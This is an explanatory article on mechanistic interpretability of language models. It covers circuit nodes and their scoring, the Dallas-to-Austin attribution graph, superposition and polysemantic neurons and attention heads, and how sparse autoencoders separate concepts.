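# Interpreting the nodes of language model circuits: neurons, attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features

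## What are the nodes of a circuit, and what counts as interpreting one?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that accounts for one of the network's behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject or completing a factual sentence. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that explains what a model does by examining the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with behavioural study, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs.

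A circuit consists of nodes and the connections between them. Researchers find the nodes largely by switching off parts of the model and recording what changes. This gives them a list of numbered units with no meanings attached. Interpreting a node means describing how it relates to the behaviour being studied, and such a description can be about more than one thing.

### The parts of a transformer

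Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments, punctuation marks) and predicts the next token. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a competent model assigns most of the probability to "Austin".

The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own and is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. It may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Leaving out some rescaling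 steps, layer ℓ updates it in two stages:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information between token positions. Each head computes weights that determine how much it copies from each position, and a separate transformation determines what it copies. In the Dallas prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "is", and only attention heads can move information about Dallas to that position.

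The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position by itself. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector after σ, and its value is the neuron's activation. An MLP block typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" more broadly, for a coordinate of any internal vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it.

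After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into one score, called a next-token logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, so a token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is about 55 times as probable.

### Circuits, and how to test them

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are units, and its edges are directed connections, each with a weight that estimates how strongly one node influences another. A node can be part of the model itself, such as a neuron or an attention head. It can also be a feature, which is a unit in a second network that researchers train to re-express the model's activations using a few active units from a very large set. This second network is a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse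 in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, so a neuron that is active at both "Dallas" and "is" can appear twice in one circuit.

Some circuits cover a whole task and come from a dataset of similar prompts, while others cover a single prompt. In both cases, researchers test the nodes by intervening on them. In ablation, they replace a node's activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and see what changes. Zero is simpler, but it can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Replacing all the activations with their averages keeps general information about the task but removes what is specific to the prompt, so it makes a sensible baseline. In steering, researchers scale a node's activation up or down and check whether the output changes.

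Ablation gives two standard scores for a circuit. Let *m* be some measure of the behaviour, usually a logit difference: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, averaged over a dataset. Write *M* for the full model, *C* for the circuit, *M∖C* for everything outside it and ∅ for the model with every node ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

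Here *m(C)* is the score when everything outside the circuit has been ablated, and *m(M∖C)* the score when the circuit itself has been.

Suppose that on a set of prompts like the Dallas one, the full model's logit difference is 4 and the fully ablated model's is 0. The circuit alone gives 3.6, so its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. The model without the circuit gives 0.2, so the circuit's completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit would score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because a score near 0 means that almost none of the behaviour remains without the circuit.

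Neither score depends on what the nodes mean. A circuit can score 0.9 without any of its nodes being labelled, and keeping a circuit small enough to label can lower its score. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, makes a verb agree with its subject when a relative clause separates them. They set a high threshold for including nodes so that there would be few enough to annotate by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

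### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Completing the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But a model might have seen so many similar sentences in training that it goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this prompt to investigate which happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024.

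They drew an attribution graph, a graph of the nodes active on one prompt with edges for their estimated influence. The nodes were mostly transcoder features. They then sorted features that play a similar part into groups, which they call supernodes, and gave each group a label. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate a set of "Texas" features, with some help from features for the word "state". Separately, "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, whose members raise the logits of capital cities. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together raise the logit of "Austin", partly by themselves and partly through a further "say Austin" group. There is also an edge that runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". The model therefore seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut. (A circuit that contained only the Texas route could look good on faithfulness and still do badly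 on completeness, because the shortcut would survive the ablation.)

An attribution graph describes a substitute model built from learned features, so the Texas step was still a hypothesis about Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by setting one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features, left "say a capital" largely unaffected and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give completions that were not capitals. They also suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that this changed the model's top answer from "Austin" at 98% to "Sacramento" at 97%. Swapping in features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", and swapping in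 those for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople", although some places that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is good evidence for a real intermediate step. The researchers fixed their labels and groupings before they ran the interventions, so they could not have fitted the labels to the results. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because their patching method guarantees that certain direct effects in earlier layers match the graph. They therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's answer, which are not guaranteed to match. It is unclear how typical this case is, since the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes. Arora and colleagues have since found an analogous circuit in the neurons of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

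### Three claims about one node

Someone who labels a node "Texas" might be making any of three claims. An input claim is that text about Texas activates the node. Researchers usually check this by running a large body of text through the model and collecting the passages where the node is most active. An output claim is that the node makes the model more likely to produce words related to Texas. Steering can test this, and listing the tokens whose logits the node directly raises is a check that takes less compute. A role claim is that the node supplies the fact that the state is Texas on a particular prompt. This claim concerns one circuit, so the evidence has to come from the node's edges in that circuit and from what happens downstream when someone suppresses or replaces the node.

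These claims often agree, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ for several nodes in the Dallas graph. One feature activates on landmarks in central Texas. "Central Texas landmarks" is correct as an input claim but wrong as a role claim, since the prompt mentions no landmark and the feature matters here because it promotes "Austin" more strongly than any other token. Lindsey and colleagues put it in the "say Austin" group.

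Another feature activates most strongly on lists of US states and their capitals, yet it promotes the capitals of countries more than those of states. The label "US state capitals" therefore describes its inputs correctly but is misleading about its outputs. "Promotes the capitals of countries" is a fair output claim but would be a poor role claim in a circuit whose answer is Austin, where the feature contributes to naming a capital of some sort. A third member of the same "say a capital" group has top output tokens that look unrelated to one another. It belongs to the group because it often activates just before the name of a country's capital. A role claim can therefore be justified even when the promoted tokens don't support any sensible output claim.

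Each feature in the "Texas" group responds to something narrower than the state as a whole. "The general idea of Texas" therefore fails as an input claim about any one of them, but it is true as a role claim about what they jointly contribute on this prompt.

Mismatches of this kind also occur in other prompts and models. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war. The feature makes sense only when both facts are considered together, because phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that leads the model to output words associated with reputation, but whose inputs have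 no simple description.

Role claims are local, because a node's role can change with the prompt. Input and output claims describe a node's general behavior, so researchers can work them out once and store them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to the Haiku study, traces how a small model completes the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. They mattered here only because "digital" starts with a D. Stored descriptions of the three features would presumably mention the word "digital" but not its first letter.

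### Polysemantic and monosemantic nodes

A node is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic when two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. This combines an input claim with an output claim. Their example of a monosemantic neuron is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when manipulated. Neurons in language models rarely have a single meaning like this, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

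Both terms depend on how finely one draws concepts. One of the "capital" features in the Dallas graph activates on the Turkish "başkenti", the Indonesian "ibu kota" and equivalent expressions in other languages. It responds to several things if one counts words but only one if one counts meanings, and most people would call it monosemantic. Similarly, whether the "Texas" features all represent one concept or each represent a different one depends on whether "Texas" counts as a single concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a natural description in human terms, but this definition doesn't specify how distinct the unit must be. Being monosemantic is therefore a matter of degree, and any count of monosemantic nodes depends partly on how the people or models doing the counting draw concepts.

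A polysemantic node can still have a clear role in a particular prompt. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues labeled a group of features "Michael Jordan", including one that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on the player's name. The label works here because the prompt doesn't mention synergy, but it would be misleading for a business report that did.

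## Why do single neurons and attention heads respond to unrelated inputs?

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. It is one of 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer language model. No short label covers all four kinds of text, so a researcher who found this neuron in a circuit would still have to work out which kind had made it active.

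Researchers first noticed such neurons in vision models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. It also quotes Olah and colleagues, who in 2017 described a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon in the brain "mixed selectivity".

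It is hard to say how common these neurons are, because the count depends on the test. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, the top neurons for positive and negative IMDB film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected by chance. But because both classes consist of film reviews, this test would count a neuron that responded only to talk about films as polysemantic.

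*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies another way to overcount polysemantic neurons. A neuron that is active on "bank" in articles about both finance and rivers may be responding to the word rather than mixing two concepts. Neither problem accounts for the neuron that Bricken and colleagues found, which responds to citations and Korean text, since these share neither a subject nor a vocabulary.

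### More concepts than dimensions

The usual explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in tiny networks trained on synthetic data. Because they chose the concepts in the data, they could check exactly how each network stored them, which nobody can do for a full language model.

If a network represents each concept as a direction, its activation vector is a sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. A space with *m* dimensions has at most *m* directions that are all at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *m*. A network can therefore represent many more concepts than it has dimensions if it can tolerate some interference, meaning that a reading along one concept's direction also picks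 up a little of the others. If there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons must help represent several.

The toy model has to squeeze *n* concepts through a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and then rebuild them. Its input *x* lists how strongly each concept is present. Each entry is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model computes

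$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and *b* is a list of constants learned in training. Column *i* of *W*, written *W_i*, is the direction for concept *i*. The matrix *WᵀW* contains the dot product of every pair of directions, so its entry in row *i* and column *j* gives the amount of concept *j* that leaks into the reading of concept *i*. Training minimises the squared error between *x* and *x'*, with each concept weighted by an importance *I_i*. (Elhage and colleagues call the inputs "features", a word that now often means the units of a sparse autoencoder, so "concepts" is clearer.)

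Without the ReLU, the model does best when it stores only the *m* most important concepts, because storing more through superposition would add more error from interference than it removed. With the ReLU, superposition can reduce the total error because the ReLU removes negative interference. A slightly negative constant in *b* can also remove small amounts of positive interference, though it shrinks the true readings a little.

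The smallest example of superposition has two concepts and one dimension. With *W* = [1, −1], the first concept raises the single hidden number and the second lowers it. The model can recover either concept when it appears alone, but when both appear they cancel and the model misses both. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected squared error for concepts that are either present or absent, each present independently with probability *p*. The error is *p* for a model that stores one concept and always reads the other as absent, and 2*p*² for the model that stores both. If each concept appears 5% of the time, these errors are 0.05 and 0.005.

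This is why overlap does little harm when concepts are sparse. Storing an extra concept helps whenever that concept appears, so the gain is proportional to *p*, the probability that it appears. In this arrangement, overlap does harm only when two concepts appear together, which happens with probability *p*². The gain therefore grows relative to the harm as concepts become rarer. Language probably contains a great many rare concepts. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

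### Three concepts at 120 degrees

With three concepts and two dimensions, one can see how the coordinates themselves come to mix concepts. Take three directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Any two of the directions are 120 degrees apart, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so every concept leaks into every other with a negative sign. Setting *b* to zero gives these results:

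| Concepts present | Hidden vector *h* | Before the ReLU | Output *x'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The model recovers a single concept exactly, because the ReLU removes the negative readings for the other two. When two concepts are present, it recovers each at half strength. When all three are equally present, their directions cancel and the hidden vector is the same as for an empty input. As Shi and colleagues note, no decoder could tell these two inputs apart.

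The first row of *W* gives the first hidden coordinate's response to each concept, which is 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the others. The second coordinate is positive for the second concept and negative for the third. Each coordinate responds to more than one concept, but the network as a whole distinguishes the three when they appear one at a time.

When each concept is present 5% of the time, this arrangement has an expected squared error of about 0.004. Giving two concepts a dimension each and dropping the third raises the error to 0.05, about thirteen times as much. This arrangement loses its advantage once each concept is present about 46% of the time.

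Training can produce arrangements like this. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to represent five concepts of varying importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the model stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In larger toy models, the concepts also formed small geometric groups, such as triangles and tetrahedra. The researchers suspected that much of this geometry was specific to the toy models, but were more confident that superposition itself would occur in real networks.

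A model may not store every concept, even when concepts are sparse. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with all concepts equally important, and describes a phase in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions but leaves some out.

Elhage and colleagues found that small models tend to learn perpendicular directions for concepts that often appear together, and overlapping directions for concepts that rarely do. This may help explain why the inputs of a polysemantic neuron look so unrelated. Korean text and HTTP requests seldom occur at the same token, so mixing them does little harm. But this is a guess based on toy models, and nobody has shown that it is why this neuron responds to both.

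### Why some neurons have one meaning

Many neurons respond to related inputs, although superposition alone might lead us to expect every neuron to respond to a mix of unrelated ones. The reason involves the nonlinear function that an MLP block applies to each neuron.

In the toy model above, *h* has no such function applied to it. Applying the same rotation to every direction in *W* would leave *WᵀW* unchanged, and so would not affect the model's output. The coordinates of *h* are therefore arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with one of them. Elhage and colleagues describe such a space as having no privileged basis, and give word embeddings and the residual stream of a transformer as examples. It makes little sense, then, to label a single coordinate of the residual stream.

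The hidden layer of an MLP block does have a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. If concepts A and B each have their own neuron, their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A ReLU leaves every combination of them intact: A and B together give (1, 1), while B at double strength gives (0, 2). If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), A and B together give (0, 1.41). B at double strength gives (−1.41, 1.41), which the ReLU also turns into (0, 1.41), so the layer can no longer distinguish the two inputs. Aligning concepts with neurons avoids this loss, so training tends to favor it.

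This incentive works against superposition. To see what happens when both are present, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model and trained it with ten concepts and five neurons. At low sparsity, each neuron represented one concept. As sparsity increased, more neurons became polysemantic, and at some levels the same model contained both kinds of neuron. A weakness of this setup is that the extra ReLU does not help the model do its task, so training will find ways to bypass it where possible.

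They therefore gave another model a task that needs the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of every input. The obvious solution uses two neurons per concept, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so 40 neurons could handle only 20 concepts. When the task had 100 concepts, trained models with 40 neurons handled more than 40 of them once the concepts were sparse enough, so superposition can support computation as well as storage. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons responded to a single concept, while a minority responded to many. The neurons for the most important concepts tended to respond to only one.

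Many of the mixed neurons had one concept with a large weight and others with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main concept, and the other concepts would show up only at lower activations. Elhage and colleagues note that this matches earlier observations of language models, where a neuron that looks interpretable from its top examples can also respond more weakly to other things. Anyone who labels neurons from their top examples alone will therefore tend to overestimate how monosemantic they are.

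There is some evidence of a similar mixture in full language models. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that early layers tend to represent many concepts in superposition, while middle layers include neurons that are each dedicated to a single high-level concept.

### Capacity

Superposition explains why a network might share neurons between concepts, but it doesn't say which concepts should share and which should get a neuron of their own. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a budgeting problem. They define the capacity of concept *i* as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

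$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A concept at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a concept that the network ignores has a capacity of 0. In the triangle, each concept has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

A model makes the best use of limited capacity by giving a concept more until the next small amount would reduce the error more if it went to another concept. If each addition to a concept's capacity reduces the error by less than the one before, several concepts can end up with a fraction of a dimension each. If each addition reduces the error by more than the one before, every concept gets either a full dimension or nothing, and there is no superposition.

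Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small model that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ *v_i x_i*², where *v_i* is the importance of concept *i*. The answer depends on the kurtosis *k* of the inputs, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. For *k* above 3, the solution is

$$C_i = 0 \ \text{ if } \ v_i \le \tfrac{2\lambda}{k-1}, \qquad 0 < C_i < 1 \ \text{ if } \ \tfrac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v_i < \lambda, \qquad C_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ v_i \ge \lambda$$

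where λ is a cut-off that makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. An input that is zero 95% of the time, and otherwise takes one of two equally likely values of opposite sign, has a kurtosis of 20. In that case, concepts whose importance is between about a tenth of λ and λ share dimensions, those above λ get one each, and those below a tenth of λ get nothing. At a kurtosis of 3 or less no concept shares.

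This account refines the superposition explanation. It predicts that the concepts most useful to a model are the easiest to find in single neurons, which agrees with the absolute-value experiment. It also means that a network can have some neurons that each represent only one concept, while its other neurons mix hundreds of less important ones. The exact thresholds are specific to the quadratic model, but tests with other activation functions gave broadly similar patterns.

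### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Neurons can also be polysemantic when a network has enough of them to give each concept its own. In the simplest case, two concepts have directions at right angles to each other, but both directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, so each neuron responds to both concepts. Shi and colleagues stress that this is not superposition, since the directions don't overlap and rotating them to line up with the neurons would separate the concepts perfectly.

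Some calculations also require neurons that respond to more than one input. The product *xy* equals ¼[(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²], so a network that multiplies two numbers this way needs neurons that respond to their sum and their difference. Someone who varied *x* and *y* one at a time would conclude that every neuron was polysemantic, even though there are only two inputs. Whether these neurons are polysemantic depends on whether "*x* + *y*" counts as one concept.

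A neuron can also come to represent unrelated concepts by chance, as Lecomte and colleagues described in *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023). A network starts training with random weights, so some neuron will happen to be slightly correlated with, say, dogs. Training strengthens that correlation. If training also favours sparse activations, the neuron with the strongest initial correlation tends to become the only one that represents dogs. If the same neuron also happens to start with the strongest correlation with aeroplanes, it can end up representing both.

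With *n* concepts and *m* neurons, a given pair of concepts has a 1/*m* chance of starting out with the same best neuron. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so with 100 concepts and 1,000 neurons we should expect about five such collisions, even though there are ten neurons for every concept. To make collisions unlikely, the number of neurons has to be on the order of the square of the number of concepts.

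Lecomte and colleagues studied how neurons come to represent unrelated concepts in a small autoencoder with a penalty on large hidden activations. The penalty pushes all weights down equally, whereas the pressure to represent a concept pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, so large weights grow and small ones shrink to zero. If two concepts have large weights of the same sign on one neuron, they interfere, and at least one of them loses its weight there. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output keeps the concepts apart, and the neuron can continue to represent both. About half of all such overlaps should have opposite signs, and the number of polysemantic neurons in the experiments followed the predicted trend.

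The set-up is quite artificial. The model saw exactly one concept at a time, so sharing a neuron never caused an error on a training example. In a comment on the report, one reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if concepts appeared together often enough. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated concepts rarely co-occur, but agreed that the effect was worth measuring. They also acknowledged that few modern networks use this penalty. ReLU neurons in an MLP block can't have negative activations, so the network would need another way to distinguish two concepts that shared a neuron, such as context. A 2024 workshop version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, presents chance as a cause in addition to superposition, not instead of it.

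Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to eliminate superposition. They trained language models with very sparse activations, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain the result with an example. Suppose exactly one of four concepts, A, B, C and D, is present at any time, and each has a different correct next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the right token for A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss,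 even though no directions overlap. Language models are trained on this kind of loss, so making activations sparse is not enough to give each neuron a single meaning.

Noise during training may also contribute. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) mentions a hypothesis that techniques such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lead networks to store information redundantly and therefore reuse neurons.

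Shi and colleagues report that no one has measured how much each cause contributes in a real language model. They argue that neuron labels can't reveal this, because labels don't show the number of concepts or the angles between their directions. Labels can also mislead. The survey cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as among those for trained neurons.

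The remedy depends on the cause. If the concepts only lie at an angle to the neurons, a rotation will separate them. But no rotation can separate more concepts than there are neurons, so in that case researchers have to look for a larger set of directions, which they do with sparse autoencoders. Superposition remains the most plausible main explanation for language models, because they have so many rare concepts to represent, but a polysemantic neuron is not by itself evidence of superposition.

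### Attention heads

An attention head is a larger unit than a neuron and can be polysemantic in more ways. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call the part that sets where a head copies from its query-key circuit, and the part that sets what it copies its output-value circuit. Each comes down to one matrix. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score that position *t* gives to position *s*, and the vector that the head then adds at *t*, are

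$$\text{score}_{ts} = h_t^\top W_{QK}\, h_s, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_s a_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, h_s$$

where *h_t* is the residual stream at position *t*, and the weights *a_ts* come from exponentiating the scores and scaling them to add up to 1.

One such pair of matrices can hold several tasks, because a matrix can be a sum of simpler ones. Suppose that

$$W_{QK} = q_1 k_1^\top + q_2 k_2^\top$$

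The score is then (*h_t*·*q*₁)(*k*₁·*h_s*) + (*h_t*·*q*₂)(*k*₂·*h_s*). If the current token has a component along *q*₁ but none along *q*₂, the second term vanishes and the head attends to positions that match *k*₁. On another token, it may attend to positions that match *k*₂ instead. *W_OV* can likewise be a sum, with one term for each kind of information to copy. In GPT-2 Small, where the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head works in 64, a head can hold up to 64 such terms without overlap.

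Tasks that share an attention head can also interfere with each other, because the head's attention weights at a position must add up to 1. If a token triggers two tasks that favour different positions equally strongly, each position gets about half the weight, and the head carries out each task at about half strength. As with neurons, this matters little if the two tasks rarely arise at the same token.

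Some heads nonetheless have a role that is easy to state, the best-known being induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later comes to "Aunt" again. A head in an earlier layer has already recorded, at the position of "Sally", that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies "Sally" forward, which makes it a likely next token. The same procedure works for any repeated sequence, so an induction head responds to many different inputs, but they are related because each repeats an earlier pattern.

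A head that performs induction may also do other things. In 2023, researchers found a clear case while tracing how a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks completes the documentation of Python functions. One head in the circuit, head 4 in layer 1, acted as an induction head in one part of the prompt and attended roughly to the previous token in another. To check whether this was a quirk of the prompt, the researchers classified about 5 million rows of the head's attention patterns on 5,000 texts from the model's training distribution. They found many other simple behaviours, all relevant to the model's performance.

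In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 Small's attention layers and examined the features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles, and that about 9% plausibly have just one.

This is the broadest evidence available, but it relies on human judgement about which roles are related and on only the ten most salient features of each head. Ten features can be enough to show that a head has unrelated roles, but not that it has only one, so the true share of polysemantic heads may be higher. Later work on a head that counts characters to track line width found that it is also polysemantic.

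Some familiar heads also looked more specialised in the survey. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, and it had been unclear why a model would need several. Their features suggested that one responds mainly when several preceding tokens match the earlier passage, while the other performs ordinary induction. The label "induction head" is correct for both but leaves out this difference, which could matter in a circuit.

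Conversely, one behaviour can be spread over several heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes that this happens when the right output depends on a combination of earlier tokens. What the model should copy from one token may depend on another token that the head is not attending to. A single head can't easily handle this, so the post argues that training will produce several heads that attend to different tokens and whose outputs interfere in a useful way. No single head's meaning would match the behaviour. The evidence comes from a one-layer toy model, so it shows at most that this arrangement is possible.

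The mixed head in the documentation model suggests a partial workaround for circuits. Neither "induction" nor "previous token" correctly describes the head in general, but each is correct at particular token positions. If a circuit treats the head at each position as a separate node, a researcher can give each node its own role. These would be role claims, so researchers would have to work them out again for the next circuit that includes the head.

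## How do sparse autoencoders and transcoders turn activations into features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites one of a model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Because of superposition, the list needs more directions than the vector has dimensions. For a residual stream with 512 dimensions, it might contain tens of thousands. Researchers train the SAE on activations recorded while the model processes text, and leave the model's own weights unchanged.

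The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into an activation *f_i* for each feature, and the decoder uses these activations to rebuild the vector:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i\, d_i$$

The encoder vector *e_i* determines when feature *i* is active, and the decoder vector *d_i* is the direction the feature adds. The constants *b_i* and *c* are also learned, and *F* is the number of features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

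Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total activation and pushes most activations to zero. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector because training could otherwise halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. With this weighting, one can treat every decoder vector as having length 1.

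The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The right value depends on how large the activations are, so Templeton and colleagues rescaled them before training. *DifFRACT* (2026) used the same λ when applying a related method to two image generators. In one, each image token had between 137 and 584 active features, depending on the layer. In the other, feature activations were about ten times smaller, so the penalty on them was weaker, and each image token had between 867 and 2,986 active features.

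### Why the penalty separates concepts

The earlier example of three concepts in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. The concepts' directions were A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE starts with four features that point right, left, up and down. It can rebuild A as 1 "right", B as 0.5 "left" plus 0.87 "up", and C as 0.5 "left" plus 0.87 "down". The "left" feature is polysemantic because it is active for both B and C. But the reconstruction error is already zero, so the first term of the loss does nothing to change these features.

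The penalty is lower when each concept has its own feature. Leaving out λ, it is 1 for A and 1.37 each for B and C in this SAE. An SAE with one feature for each concept also reconstructs everything perfectly, but its penalty is only 1 for each. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because steps that add up to a vector of length 1 have a total length of at least 1, and exactly 1 only if they all point the same way as the vector. The penalty is therefore lowest when each vector that occurs often has its own direction.

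An SAE could reduce the penalty further by using "left" alone for both B and C, with an activation of 0.5. But it would then lose the vertical part of each vector, which gives a squared error of 0.75 per vector. As long as λ is small, this error outweighs the reduction in the penalty. So the penalty discourages building one concept out of several features, and the reconstruction error discourages merging several concepts into one feature.

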